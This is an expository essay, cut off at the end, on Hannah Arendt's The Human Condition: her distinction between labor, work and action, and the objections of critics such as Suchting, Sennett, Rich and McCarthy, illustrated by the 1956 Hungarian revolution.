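# Labor, work and action in Hannah Arendt's The Human Condition

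## Why Arendt divided human activity into three

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-born political philosopher who lived and taught in the United States from 1941. *The Human Condition* (Arendt, 1958) divides the active side of human life into three activities. Labor meets bodily needs that soon return. Work makes lasting things. Action is what people begin among themselves by word and deed, and it produces no object. Her terms take some getting used to because everyday English treats "labor" and "work" as synonyms, and someone who "goes to work" may spend the day on any of the three activities.

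Arendt grew up in a secular Jewish family. She studied philosophy with Martin Heidegger at Marburg and then moved to Heidelberg, where Karl Jaspers supervised her dissertation on Augustine's concept of love. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt* (2006), Hitler's rise to power forced her to flee in 1933, and she worked for Jewish refugee organisations in Paris until the war drove her to New York. Her 1951 study of the Nazi and Stalinist regimes, *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, left a gap that led her to write *The Human Condition*.

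### From a book on Marx to a book on activity

*The Origins of Totalitarianism* covered what preceded Nazi racism at length but omitted the Marxist background to Stalin's rule. Arendt planned to fill this gap with a study called "Totalitarian Elements in Marxism". According to the political theorist Margaret Canovan, who wrote the introduction to the 1998 edition of Arendt's *The Human Condition*, the Marx book never appeared, but much of its thinking went into lectures at Princeton in 1953 and the University of Chicago in April 1956. The Chicago lectures became *The Human Condition*. One of the conclusions Arendt kept was that Marx had misunderstood political action by treating it as a mixture of work and labor.

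The titles Arendt considered for Chicago show that her attention was on labor. Citing archival letters, Imbrasaite (2025) reports in *Über die Elemente und Ursprünge des modernen Arbeitsparadigmas* that the first was probably "Labor & Equality in the Modern Age", in April 1955. That summer Arendt proposed "The Labor of our Body and the Work of our Hands", and only later "Vita Activa". Imbrasaite concludes that the book centers on labor and the modern world's sudden esteem for it, and that readers miss this because they look mainly at action.

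Arendt herself gave a different reason. In a research proposal to the Rockefeller Foundation, which Canovan dates to about 1959, she called the book a preliminary exercise, needed "to separate action conceptually from other human activities". She wrote this after the book was published, when she was planning a larger work of political theory, so she may have made her motive sound neater than it was. The two accounts are compatible. She seems to have started from a puzzle about labor and found that she could not state it without distinguishing labor from the activities it was being confused with.

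### The view from contemplation

To explain why people confused such different things, Arendt traces the history of the term *vita activa*, or "active life". Philosophers had always defined it by its opposite, the *vita contemplativa*, or life of contemplation.

Arendt begins with Aristotle, who named three ways of life that a free man might choose: bodily pleasure, the affairs of the city-state (the *bios politikos*), and philosophical inquiry into eternal things. He left out the slave's labor, the free craftsman's making and the merchant's trade because each served something necessary or merely useful. Of the three activities Arendt separates, then, only action counted as a way of life. Medieval writers translated *bios politikos* as *vita activa*, but by then the city-state had gone and the term had widened to include every kind of engagement with the things of this world. In Arendt's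 reading, this change lowered action to one of the necessities of earthly life, rather than raising labor and craft, and left contemplation as the only free way of life.

Contemplation in this tradition is a wordless stillness in which truth reveals itself, and even the silent inner dialogue of thought would break it. Anyone who takes that stillness as the standard will divide life into quiet and unquiet, so hauling water, carving a chair and addressing an assembly all count simply as unquiet. Arendt charges that the weight philosophers gave to contemplation "has blurred the distinctions and articulations within the vita activa itself".

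Marx and Nietzsche reversed the old ranking of contemplation above activity, but Arendt thinks they kept its categories and its assumption that one central concern must govern everything people do. She rejects that assumption. The contemplative life aims at eternity, which lies outside time and which no activity can express. The active life, as the Greeks first understood it, aimed at immortality, meaning endurance within time, on this earth, through works, deeds and words that deserve to last. She holds that neither concern is superior to the other. A thinker who sits down to write out his thoughts stops caring chiefly about the eternal and starts caring about leaving a trace. Her exception is Socrates, who wrote nothing.

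In *Labor, Work, Action*, a lecture published after her death, Arendt (1987) argues that contemplation depends on the active life rather than the reverse. Many people go through life without contemplating anything, and nobody can contemplate all the time. The philosopher needs labor to keep him alive, work to house him, and action to organise the peace in which he can be quiet. The lecture also complicates the charge that contemplation blurred the distinctions between the three activities. Arendt now writes that they did have an order when seen from contemplation, with the craftsman's work at the top and labor still at the bottom, while politics earned respect only so far as it imitated craft and produced lasting results. If all distinctions vanished from that standpoint, it should not yield a ranking. Her remark that the philosophers did not always make the new order explicit partly explains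 this, since they mostly ignored the differences in theory but let one activity serve as the model for the others in practice.

### Three activities, three conditions

Arendt defines the three activities in about two pages at the start of the book. She matches each with a "condition", one of the basic circumstances of human life on earth.

Labor corresponds to the body's biological process of growth, metabolism and eventual decay. Labor supplies what this process needs, and the human condition of labor is life itself.

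Work corresponds to what Arendt calls the unnaturalness of human existence, and its condition is worldliness. This term depends on her distinction between the earth and the world. The earth is given, and it may be the only place in the universe where human beings can move and breathe without effort or artifice. The world is the setting of made things that people have built on the earth, which houses each life and should outlast it. Life itself stays outside this artificial setting, and through life human beings remain related to all other organisms. Everyone therefore belongs to both, but Arendt thought her contemporaries were growing restless with the earth. Her prologue opens with the satellite of 1957, which one American reporter greeted as a step toward escape from "imprisonment to the earth", and then turns to a second threatening event, automation.

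Action goes on directly between people, without things or matter as intermediaries. Its condition is plurality, "the fact that men, not Man, live on the earth and inhabit the world". People are all human, yet no one is the same as anyone else who has ever lived or will live. If they were copies of one model, their behavior would follow from their shared nature, as a stone's does, and action would be a pointless luxury. Arendt also finds this idea in Roman usage, where "to be among men" was a synonym for "to live", and in one of the two creation stories in Genesis, where God creates "them", male and female. In the other story, God creates a single man and then multiplies him. Life and worldliness also bear on politics, but plurality is the condition that politics both requires and arises from.

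A little later, Arendt distinguishes action from labor and work by imagining a person with no one else around. A solitary being could still labor, but it would be an *animal laborans*, a laboring animal, in the most literal sense. A solitary maker could still build a world, but he would be its only inhabitant and would resemble a minor god more than *homo faber*, man the maker. Labor and work would therefore lose something human in isolation, but action requires the constant presence of others and cannot even be imagined without it.

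The most general condition, that people are born and die, underlies the other three. Arendt calls these facts natality and mortality. In the Greek view she is reporting, animals exist as members of a species that procreation keeps going forever, while each human life has its own story from birth to death. She therefore defines mortality as moving in a straight line through a nature where everything else moves in circles.

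Each activity responds to this differently. Labor keeps the individual and the species alive. Work lends some permanence to lives that have little. Action founds and preserves political bodies, which makes remembrance, and therefore history, possible. All three are also connected to birth, because they provide and preserve the world for newcomers, who arrive in it "as strangers". Action has the closest connection, because a birth is a beginning that can make itself felt in the world only if the newcomer can begin something in turn. Minnich, in *Action in Hannah Arendt (1905–1975)*, summarizes these ideas by saying that everyone is born, everyone is unique, and each new beginning enters a world that was already there. Arendt suggests that natality, not mortality, may be the central category of political thought, which Canovan contrasts with Heidegger's stress on death.

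The activities also differ in how they begin and end. In a passage of the lecture excerpted on the research site For Work / Against Work, Arendt says that work ends when the object is finished, while labor follows the body's repeating cycle until the body dies. Action has a clear beginning, but it sets off processes that the people who act can neither foresee nor control.

| | Labor (*Arbeiten*) | Work (*Herstellen*) | Action (*Handeln*) |
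|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Life itself | Worldliness | Plurality |
| Figure | *Animal laborans* | *Homo faber* | *Zoon politikon* |
| Product | Goods that people soon consume | Durable things | No thing, though it may leave a story |
| Shape in time | A circle that stops only at death | A definite beginning and end | A beginning with no foreseeable end |
| Birth and death | Sustains the individual and the species | Gives mortal lives a setting that outlasts them | Closest to birth; makes remembrance possible |

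Aristotle's "political animal" appears in the last column because the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt (1906—1975)* pairs it with Arendt's two Latin names.

The German names come from Arendt's own German version of 1960, *Vita activa oder Vom tätigen Leben*, whose central chapters are titled "Die Arbeit", "Das Herstellen" and "Das Handeln". Höfer (2022), in *Homo mundanus*, lists them as the three basic activities. The German makes the middle term, work, clearer to an English reader. *Herstellen* means producing or fabricating and isn't used for having a job, whereas *Arbeit* is the ordinary German word for employment. Hannah Gerlach, who helps coordinate the critical edition of Arendt's writings at the Freie Universität Berlin, warns that neither language version is simply a translation of the other.

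The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that the book presents labor, work and action in ascending order of importance. The lecture supports this reading, since Arendt takes it as plain there that action held the highest place, in agreement with Greek opinion before Plato. Canovan objects to the picture of a philosopher recommending a life of heroic deeds, because so much of the book concerns the dangers of action and the need for a stable world to contain it. The two readings can both be right, since Arendt ranks action first among the three but also thinks that a life of action alone would be impossible.

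### Conditions and not a human nature

Arendt denies that her list of basic activities, which places one above the others, is a theory of human nature. She writes that the activities and their conditions do not add up to a human nature, and that a longer list would not either, because existence could still be human without any one of the items. Her example is emigration to another planet. People there would live under conditions almost wholly of their own making, and neither labor nor work nor action nor thought as we know it would make sense any longer. They would still be human, but the only thing one could say about their "nature" is that they were still conditioned beings.

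Arendt holds that whatever people come into lasting contact with becomes a condition of their lives, including the things they have made. The German title of the first chapter, "Die menschliche Bedingtheit", conveys this better than the English because it means something like human conditionedness. But these conditions never determine people completely, so they cannot explain who anyone is. A definition of human nature would have to treat a "who" as if it were a "what". We can define the things around us because we are not those things, but doing the same for ourselves would be like "jumping over our own shadows", and only a god could define human nature, if it exists.

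Some of Arendt's own sentences seem to conflict with this. She calls action "the exclusive prerogative of man", beyond the reach of beast or god, which sounds like a claim about human essence. The two claims are consistent if read narrowly, because a capacity may belong to human beings alone without every human life depending on it. Similarly, she says in the prologue that the capacities she describes cannot be irretrievably lost so long as the human condition itself does not change. This is a weaker guarantee of permanence than a fixed human nature would give, and the planet example shows that she intended it to be weaker.

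The three categories also classify activities rather than people or occupations. A farmer labors when he brings in food for the household, works when he raises a barn, and acts when he calls the village together to resist a new law. Arendt even finds an element of action, in the sense of initiative, in all human activities. She also allows that people can misconceive what they are doing. In her own society, she thought, even presidents and prime ministers regarded their offices as jobs necessary to the life of society, and only a few solitary intellectuals still thought of what they did as work rather than as a way of making a living. This leaves unclear how much the category depends on the activity and how much on the attitude of the person doing it.

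Arendt leaves thinking out of the scheme, although she calls it the highest and perhaps purest activity of which people are capable. The book covers only activities that tradition and current opinion place "within the range of every human being", and thinkers had always assumed, "perhaps wrongly" in her view, that only a few people knew thought as a living experience. On the last page she suggests that thinking might surpass labor, work and action if the test were the sheer experience of being active. She closes with Cato's saying that a man is never more active than when he does nothing.

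The publisher Wallstein Verlag describes Arendt's final project, *The Life of the Mind*, as the intended sequel to *The Human Condition*. It was to cover thinking, willing and judging, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups under the *vita contemplativa*. That label fits poorly with the 1958 book, where contemplation begins only when thought has stopped. Arendt finished the volumes on thinking and willing but had barely begun the one on judging when she died in December 1975.

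## Whether labor and work differ in kind

Arendt admitted that her distinction between labor and work was unusual and that earlier theorists offered little more than scattered remarks in its favor. In *Seyla Benhabib on Arendt's Reading of Marx*, Harcourt (2025) quotes the political theorist Seyla Benhabib's judgment that critics have attacked the distinction more than any other part of Arendt's theory of activity. The dispute is over whether a baker and a carpenter do two kinds of activity or one kind whose products last for different lengths of time.

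### Bread and tables

Arendt begins by observing that European languages, ancient and modern, have two unrelated words for what most speakers now treat as one activity: *ponein* and *ergazesthai* in Greek, *travailler* and *ouvrer* in French, *arbeiten* and *werken* in German. Only the words for labor carry a clear sense of pain, and *travailler* comes from *tripalium*, a kind of torture. The noun "work" can also refer to a finished product, whereas "labor", according to Arendt, refers only to the activity.

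That last claim is too strong. German students call a paper they hand in an *Arbeit*, and Arendt herself, in a footnote, quotes the Grimm dictionary's observation that by the nineteenth century the word's sense of "product" had overtaken its sense of "hardship". The paired words are good evidence that speakers once felt a difference between toil and making, but weaker evidence that the difference lies where Arendt places it.

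Arendt puts more weight on the things themselves. A loaf of bread lasts about a day, while a table may outlive several generations of owners. The loaf is short-lived because eating it destroys it, and it spoils even if nobody eats it. A table also wears out, but nobody uses it in order to wear it out, and even the flimsiest shoes will keep if nobody wears them. Arendt writes that destruction is "incidental to use but inherent in consumption".

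Arendt also holds that the things people use, unlike food, let them recover a sense of their own identity. A person's moods and opinions change from year to year, but the person can come back to the same chair and the same table.

### The laborer's circle and the maker's sequence

People must eat in order to labor and labor in order to eat, so Arendt thinks it is pointless to ask which is the means and which is the end. Effort and satisfaction follow each other closely in this cycle, and their rhythm gives people a happiness in simply being alive that she thinks no finished product can give.

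Labor's second task is to keep the made world from decaying. Floors get dirty and paint peels, and every day someone has to repair the waste of the day before. Hercules cleaned the Augean stables as one of his twelve labors, but Arendt remarks that only a mythological stable stays clean afterwards. Ordinary chores are painful because of their relentless repetition.

Work starts from a model, which may be a mental image or a drawing. The maker gets his material by doing violence to nature, as when he kills a tree for its wood or interrupts one of nature's slower processes by tearing stone out of the earth. He then shapes the material to the model, making a new thing that no longer depends on him. Arendt calls this reification, the turning of a material, an image or a thought into a lasting thing. Because the maker is master of the whole process, he can also destroy what he has made and survive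 the loss.

Arendt distinguishes multiplication from repetition, though a carpenter who makes fifty chairs may seem to repeat himself as much as a cook who makes fifty dinners. Her distinction depends on the carpenter's model, which exists before he starts and is still there when he finishes. The cook has to make another dinner because hunger returns and the last dinner is gone, whereas all fifty chairs can stand in the same room. The carpenter makes a second chair because he needs the income or because customers want more chairs, but the first chair was complete without it. Arendt suggests that Plato's theory of eternal ideas, in which one idea presides over many perishable things, owed its plausibility to this experience of craftsmen.

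Arendt calls works of art the most worldly of all things because they are the most durable. Sitting on a chair fulfils its purpose but also wears it out. A painting has no such use, and using it could only damage it. Art comes from thought, but thought leaves nothing behind unless the writer stops thinking and works with his hands. Writing the thought down turns it into a "dead letter" until a reader brings it back to life. Poetry stays closest to living thought because rhythm fixes a poem in the memory without paper. Even so, Arendt says that someone must eventually write the poem down, because memory depends on tangible reminders.

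### The limits of each activity

Labor can produce a surplus, since one person's effort can feed several people. But the surplus consists of more things to consume, so it sustains more life without adding anything lasting to the world.

Work leaves something behind, but the maker cannot say what final purpose it serves. The finished chair justifies felling the tree, but it then becomes a means to comfort or trade, which in turn serve something else. The German writer Lessing asked the utilitarian philosophers of his day, "And what is the use of use?" Arendt thinks they had no answer because they confused doing something "in order to" get a result with doing it "for the sake of" whatever gives it meaning.

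Kant stopped the regress of means and ends by declaring every human being an end in himself. Arendt worries that if people are the only ends, then trees, rivers and tables are all merely means. She finds the same worry in Plato's attack on Protagoras, who made man the measure of the things he uses. Someone who judges everything by that measure sees the wind only as warmth or refreshment, and no longer as a force of nature.

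Arendt says the trouble comes when people extend the workshop's standard of usefulness to everything else. Making things does not directly cause it, since the maker sees the finished object as independent and complete. A carpenter who also cares whether a chair is beautiful already has another standard to judge by.

### Why earlier thinkers missed the difference

If labor and work differ as plainly as bread, which is eaten, and tables, which last, earlier thinkers should have drawn the distinction long before 1958. Arendt attributes their failure to do so to ancient contempt for labor and modern enthusiasm for it.

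The early Greeks distinguished household slaves from craftsmen, who worked for the people at large. As politics took up more of the citizens' time, they came to look down on anything else that demanded effort, and the distinction faded. Arendt argues that the ancients thought serving bodily needs was slavish in itself and kept slaves in order to escape it, whereas modern historians often say that the ancients despised labor because slaves did it. She describes ancient slavery as "the attempt to exclude labor from the conditions of man's life". She calls it a violent injustice and adds that it also harmed the masters, because a life without effort loses its vitality.

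She also overstates her case when she denies that ancient slavery was a device for cheap labor or profit. Xenophon reports that the Athenian general Nicias hired out a thousand slaves to a contractor in the silver mines for a daily fee.

Modern thinkers moved labor from the lowest rank of human activities to the highest. Locke made it the source of property, Smith the source of wealth, and Marx the source of all productivity and of humanity itself. Arendt charges that each of them credited labor with what only work can do. Locke needed property that lasts, but the things people labor for soon spoil, so he had to bring in money, which doesn't. Smith considered the services of "menial servants" unproductive because they perish as soon as they are performed. Arendt thinks his division between productive and unproductive labor was her distinction between work and labor in a prejudiced form. She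 also notes that the economist Thorstein Veblen called a material product the "lasting evidence" of labor but then added that it is usually something to consume.

Marx went furthest, in Arendt's view, because he located productivity in labor power, the capacity of a living body to produce more than it needs to survive. By this measure, bread and tables are equivalent. She also accuses him of contradicting himself, because he defines human beings by their labor and then promises a revolution that will free them from it, which leaves a choice between "productive slavery and unproductive freedom".

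### Tilled soil and other hard cases

The philosopher W. A. Suchting (1962), in *Marx and Hannah Arendt's The Human Condition*, objects that durability is a quantity and so cannot mark an essential difference between two activities. He is right about durability alone, since a tin of beans can last longer than a paper cup. But the beans still exist to be eaten and the cup does not, so the contrast between consuming and using still holds. That contrast is not always clear, since people use a candle by burning it up.

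Arendt herself raises the case of farming. A farmer plows for food, but years of plowing also turn wilderness into farmland, which outlasts every harvest, so labor seems to become work if it goes on long enough. She replies that a field never becomes an independent thing. A use object needs only ordinary care once its maker has finished, whereas a field goes wild unless someone keeps laboring on it.

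Her reply holds for plowing but not for everything that farmers do. Palacios Morales (2022), in *De conceptos a experiencias*, points out that farmers also clear forests and build terraces, and that the olive groves of Jaén have shaped the whole landscape there. A stone terrace has a plan, a material and a finished state, and it may outlast the family that built it. The line between ordinary care and renewed labor is also a matter of degree, since a thatched roof needs a good deal of attention too. Arendt gives a better answer in an earlier passage, which For Work / Against Work excerpts. She distinguishes things that people fabricate from things that they take care of, such as cultivated land, but she doesn't treat care as a separate activity alongside labor, work and action.

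Arendt's tests for distinguishing labor from work give conflicting results for cooking. Dinner disappears within the hour, which makes cooking labor. But a cook often follows a recipe that exists before the dish and survives it, and the cooking ends when the dish is ready, which are marks of work. Arendt cannot separate the cook from the carpenter by skill, because she says that cooking and cleaning take skill just as writing a book does. She even says that the trades Cicero thought lowest, including those of cooks and butchers, are not necessarily sheer laboring.

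Palacios Morales adds that a potato omelette or a chickpea stew fills the stomach but also belongs to a food culture, and that the custom of sharing it outlasts the table it is eaten at. Arendt could answer that the written recipe is a lasting thing and the omelette is still food. This answer is fair, but it makes cooking a form of labor that follows a model, so following a model cannot be enough to make an activity count as work.

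Nursing and raising children fit the distinction between labor and work worst, because it contrasts things consumed with things used and has no place for people. Nursing resembles labor in that a patient who is washed and fed today will need the same tomorrow, but successful nursing also leaves a person in better health. Raising a child involves the same repeated meals and washing, and Arendt praises Marx for seeing labor and procreation as two forms of one fertile process. But the child who grows up is neither a consumer good nor an object built to a model, and much of the activity consists of talking to someone new to the world.

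### Whether Arendt misread Marx

Marx's defenders deny that he missed the difference between bodily toil and purposeful making. Suchting points to the passage in *Capital* where Marx says that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he first raises the building in his imagination. This description of human labor matches Arendt's account of the maker and his model. Arendt quoted the passage but argued that Marx was now speaking of work, "with which he is not concerned", and that imagination played no role in his labor theory. Suchting calls this simply false, since the passage comes from Marx's central discussion of the labor process. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh took a similar view in 1979, describing labor in Marx as "a purposive and planned activity" and not an exertion of raw bodily energy (quoted in Holman 2011, *Reconsidering Hannah Arendt's Reading of Marx*).

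Suchting also responds to the supposed contradiction. Marx wrote that the realm of freedom begins where labor "determined through want and external utility" ends. Arendt includes the quoted clause in one place but omits it in an earlier footnote, which makes Marx seem to promise an end to all labor. Elsewhere Marx expected labor to become "life's prime want" under communism. Iakovou (2023), in *On the Utopia of the End of Alienation*, traces the error to a confusion between labor as a permanent human activity and labor as capitalism organizes it. In Arendt's terms, Iakovou says, Marx's complaint is that capitalism turns all work into labor.

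The critics have the stronger argument about what Marx meant. Arendt's distinction can still hold, and Iakovou's translation helps to show why, since it needs both words. Berkowitz (2020), in *A Politics of Meaning*, reports a similar point from Benhabib, who credits Arendt with showing that Marx's theory of alienation concerns work rather than labor.

Holman argues that labor in Marx can feed people, build a world of objects and express freedom at once, so Arendt's divisions are either false or apply only under capitalism. But one activity can do several distinct things, and even a society without alienation would still have to bake bread every day.

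### Thinking hands and household care

The sociologist Richard Sennett, a former student of Arendt's, objects in *The Craftsman* (2008) that her laborer starts to think only when the labor is over. In his view, people think and feel while they make things. The French sociologist Georges Friedmann, whom Arendt read and criticized, held a related position. Smith explains in *Arendt's Anti-Humanism of Labour* that, for Friedmann, a whole human being takes part in even the simplest repetitive task, and the experience shapes who that person is.

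Arendt did not deny that people think while they labor. She cites a German investigation in which about 90 percent of workers preferred monotonous tasks, and reports that workers like such tasks because they can think about something else. Sennett, however, means thinking about the task itself. Arendt could better reply that the distinction concerns what an activity leaves in the world, and a cook's meal is eaten however much thought went into it. Sennett's objection is stronger against her portrait of the *animal laborans* as a creature imprisoned in its own body, because a cook watching a sauce is attending to something outside herself.

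The poet Adrienne Rich made a broader complaint in her 1976 essay "Conditions for Work". She was dismayed that Arendt wrote at such length about labor and the common world without asking how household labor had kept women out of that world. Rich described women's cleaning, mending and care as work that protects and repairs the world.

Arendt saw that cleaning and repair are more closely connected with the world than feeding is, because they defend it against decay. She also noted that the modern age emancipated workers and women at nearly the same time, and she linked this to the loss of the belief that bodily functions should be hidden. But she did not pursue the question of who does the chores. *On Animal Laborans and Homo Politicus in Hannah Arendt* defends her by arguing that she opposed the futility of laboring, not the people who labor. This clears her of contempt for the working class,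 but "futility" is a poor word for labor that keeps a roof from falling in. If houses and tables last only because someone looks after them, then this kind of labor does leave something behind, and the durability of the world is partly its result.

### Kinds of task or ways of life

Since so many activities fit both categories, Palacios Morales proposes reading labor and work as experiences, meaning the mentalities and ways of life of the *animal laborans* and *homo faber*. She thinks sorting individual tasks misses Arendt's purpose, which was to understand modern society. Smith likewise finds that much of what Arendt says about labor does not describe a type of task. Some of it describes a preference for consumption and a lack of interest in anything higher than staying alive and enjoying life.

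Arendt gives this reading some support. In Homer, Odysseus helps to build his own house and the princess Nausicaa washes her brothers' linen, and neither loses any standing. Arendt comments that an activity that shows independence in one person can show slavishness in someone who does it only to survive. She also says that when a craftsman makes things to earn his living, his working coincides with his laboring.

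But if labor and work were only mentalities, as this reading holds, Arendt's comparison of bread and tables would prove very little. She thought earlier theories had gone wrong by looking at the laborer's effort or attitude, so she looked at the products instead. She called the difference between a loaf and a table "more obvious and decisive" than the difference between a baker and a carpenter.

The two readings can be combined, but the distinction then becomes less objective than Arendt wanted. She complains that modern people devour their houses, furniture and cars as though these would spoil if left alone. A chair that its owner throws out after a year was made by the same process, shaping material to fit a model, as one that a family keeps for a century. So whether a chair becomes part of a lasting world depends on its owners as well as its maker.

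## Whether action can be kept apart from need and from making

Arendt separates labor from work mainly by comparing their products. Action leaves no product, so she separates it from both by what it reveals about the person who acts. Critics doubt that the separation holds. People bring hunger, wages and housing into politics, which puts action close to labor, and they talk of making laws and building states, which puts it close to work.

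### Who someone is

If someone asked us about a new colleague, we might say that she is clever, impatient and good with figures. Arendt calls these qualities "what" somebody is, because many other people share each of them. "Who" the colleague is shows in everything she says and does, but when we try to put it into words, we end up describing a type. She can display a talent or hide a fault, but she can't control the "who", and other people see it more clearly than she does. Arendt compares it to the *daimon* of Greek religion, a spirit that looks over a man's shoulder all his life and is visible only to those he meets.

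Socrates is Arendt's best example. He wrote nothing, and we know far more about Aristotle's opinions than about his. But she thinks we know better who Socrates was than who Aristotle was, because we know Socrates' story.

Arendt writes that entering the human world by word and deed is "like a second birth", in which a person responds to the bare fact of having been physically born by beginning something. Hunger forces people to labor and usefulness prompts them to work, but neither accounts for this beginning. Speech has to accompany the deed, because other people can see what someone did but cannot tell what it meant to him until he speaks.

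Some deeds do not reveal who the doer is. In modern war, Arendt says, people act only for their own side and against the enemy, and words become propaganda. She takes the monuments to the Unknown Soldier as evidence that people after 1918 still wanted to find a "who" in four years of slaughter and could not.

Arendt thinks people can live a human life without laboring or working, but not without speech and action. A slaveholder makes others labor for him, and a parasite enjoys the world's things without adding any. She considers both lives human, though they may be unjust. A life without speech and action, she writes, "is literally dead to the world".

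Some twenty pages later, however, Arendt says that most people do not live in the "space of appearance", which opens wherever people show themselves to one another in speech and action. She lists the slaves and foreigners of antiquity, and the jobholders of her own day. It would be absurd to conclude that none of them had a human life. In her 1981 essay *Justice*, which appeared in Spanish as *Justicia. Acerca de la relación entre público y privado* (2005), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin suggests that Arendt may have meant both ordinary action, which can happen anywhere, and great action, which needs a public stage. This distinction preserves the claim about human life, since slaves also talked, quarrelled and took initiatives. But Arendt would then need a further argument for politics, because a household or a circle of friends would be enough to keep a life human.

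### From a march to a story

Every deed falls into what Arendt calls the "web" of human relationships, the existing ties and aims of other people. The people it affects can respond, and each response is a new deed that affects still more people. Laws and borders slow this process but do not reliably contain it. The person who began it becomes the hero of a story but never its author. Achilles comes closest to being the author of his own story, but only because he dies before anything more can follow from his deed.

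Arendt praises the Hungarian revolution of 1956 in *The Human Condition*. On October 23, students in Budapest marched for sixteen demands, including free elections, the withdrawal of Soviet troops and a minimum wage. Other people joined them. Some pulled down a statue of Stalin, and others went to the radio building to have the demands broadcast, where the security police opened fire. Soldiers and factory workers handed out weapons. Within days, people had formed councils in towns and factories, and a new prime minister, the reform Communist Imre Nagy, had announced the end of one-party rule. The students had started all this without planning it. On November 4, Soviet tanks moved in to crush the revolution.

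Arendt would distinguish the power of the councils from the violence of the tanks. Power, in her sense, arises among people when they act together and disappears when they disperse. Nobody can store it the way an army stores shells. She thinks that tyrants, however well armed, are politically impotent because violence can destroy power but cannot replace it. Bernstein (2011), in *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power*, defends the distinction by arguing that Arendt knew how often the two occur together and was separating concepts rather than events.

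The marchers faced two problems that Arendt finds in all action. They could not undo what they had started, which she calls irreversibility, and they could not know where it would lead, which she calls unpredictability. More information would not have let them predict the outcome, because it depended on what other people would decide to begin.

Arendt's remedy for irreversibility is forgiveness. Without it, she argues, a single deed would confine a person for life to its consequences. Vengeance is the expected reaction to a wrong and prolongs its consequences, whereas forgiveness is a new act that nobody could have predicted. She credits Jesus of Nazareth with discovering the role of forgiveness in human affairs but thinks the discovery holds outside religion. She also argues that people can forgive only what they could punish, and that some crimes can be neither punished nor forgiven.

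Promises are the remedy for unpredictability. They create "islands of predictability" in an otherwise open future, and they lose their force when people try to make them cover all of it. Forgiveness and promises both require other people, since nobody can forgive himself or be securely bound by a promise made only to himself.

The events in Hungary include examples of both remedies, though Arendt's book doesn't make the connection. On October 28 Nagy declared an amnesty for those who had taken part in the fighting. After the invasion he took refuge in the Yugoslav embassy, and the new government under János Kádár promised him safe conduct in writing. Soviet soldiers seized him as he left, and in June 1958 Kádár's government had him hanged. A promise helps only if those who could break it choose not to, so promising, Arendt's second remedy, is as fragile as the action it is meant to stabilize.

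Arendt holds that the full meaning of a deed appears only when its story has ended, and to the storyteller rather than to those who took part. She also holds that greatness lies in the performance and not in its success, so a defeated revolution may still be great. In 1958 she wrote that if the Hungarians had shown only that the political spirit of the labor movement was still alive, their sacrifices "were not in vain". In June 1989 a vast crowd attended Nagy's reburial in Budapest, and communist rule in Hungary ended a few months later. So the story she told in 1958 had not ended, and it is hard to say when such a story would. It is safer to claim only that later storytellers see things the participants could not, and that still later storytellers may correct them.

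### Acting as if one were making

Because action is uncertain, the control that makers have over their work looks attractive. Arendt argues that philosophers since Plato have tried to give politics the same reliability by replacing acting with making.

Arendt begins with two Greek verbs, *archein*, to begin or lead, and *prattein*, to carry through. In Homer the two belong together, because a leader needs companions to finish what he starts and they need him for an occasion to act. Plato separates them in the *Statesman*, where the ruler knows what should be done but leaves the doing to his subjects, who don't need to know why. *Archein* comes to mean "to rule". Plato drew partly on the household, where a master gave orders to slaves, and partly on the craftsman's shop, since his philosopher-king looks to the ideas as a carpenter looks to the model of a bed.

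Aristotle himself distinguished acting from making, but Arendt points out that he treats acting as making when he explains why benefactors love the people they help more than those people love them. He says the benefactor has made something of the recipient's life and loves it as a poet loves his poems. Arendt comments that thinking of a kindness in this way spoils the relationship it should have established.

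Arendt argues that treating politics as a kind of making invites coercion because, in her account, every maker does violence to his material. If a state is something to be made, then its citizens are the material, and whoever has the plan may force them to fit it. The saying that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs expresses this logic. Arendt does not think better ends would solve the problem, since anyone who believes that an end justifies its means will find it hard to rule out any means that works.

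Her argument is convincing where one person designs and others obey, but less so for constitutions. The Greeks counted lawmaking as a craft that came before politics, like building the city wall, and a city could hire a foreigner to do it. Arendt reports this view without adopting it, and she admires the Romans for treating founding and lawmaking as political deeds. But a constitution has drafts, a final text and a date of completion, which are marks of work. She could answer that only the document is made, while the founding consists of the promises that people exchange when they adopt it and renew when they amend it. That is a good answer, but it concedes that lasting political action regularly involves making.

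### What would be left to debate

The boundary between action and need has caused more trouble. Arendt again takes her model from Greece, where the household looked after survival under the master's command, while citizens met as equals in the city to deal with other things. In modern times, she argues, a third sphere, "the social", has absorbed both, and a whole nation runs its economy like one enormous household. Society expects its members to behave predictably, which is why statistics can describe them, and administrators take over from citizens. In *On Revolution* (1963) she went further, claiming that the French Revolution failed because desperate poverty overwhelmed the concern for freedom, and that every attempt to solve the social question by political means has led to terror. Only technology, she thought, could relieve poverty.

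At a 1972 conference in Toronto on Arendt's work, her friend the novelist Mary McCarthy asked what people were supposed to do in public if they could not concern themselves with the social. McCarthy (1984) recalled the exchange in Partisan Review. If housing, school lunches and welfare payments were mere administration, she could see nothing left to do once a republic had its constitution except war, diplomacy and oratory. As McCarthy remembered it, Arendt agreed and did not seem troubled.

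The published transcript shows Arendt less at ease. She admitted that she had asked herself the same question, and replied that the content of public business changes from one age to another. When others pressed her, she proposed a test. Where experts can work out the right measure, they should carry it out, and debate is for matters that nobody can settle with certainty. She thought housing raised both kinds of question. Whether a neighborhood should be racially integrated is a political question, but on whether everybody should have decent housing, she said "there shouldn't be any debate" (quoted in McLaurin 2002, *Rereading Hannah Arendt on Bureaucracy, Administration, and Associations*).

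The test improves on the book because it sorts questions by whether they have a calculable answer rather than by whether they concern the body. But it doesn't keep housing out of politics. People who agree that everyone should have a decent home still disagree about what counts as decent, who should pay and whose street should change, and no expert can calculate the answers. McLaurin finds that Arendt's remarks on administration conflict with one another and weaken the distinction between the administrative and the political.

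McCarthy remembered that Arendt was fond of practical schemes. Arendt thought hot breakfasts would solve New York's school problems, and during the Berlin crisis of 1961 she proposed moving West Berlin, building by building, out of the Soviet zone. McCarthy later decided that Arendt would have classed the Berlin move as engineering. Yet the decision to uproot a city's population would surely have been political, regardless of who carried it out.

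### Justice and power

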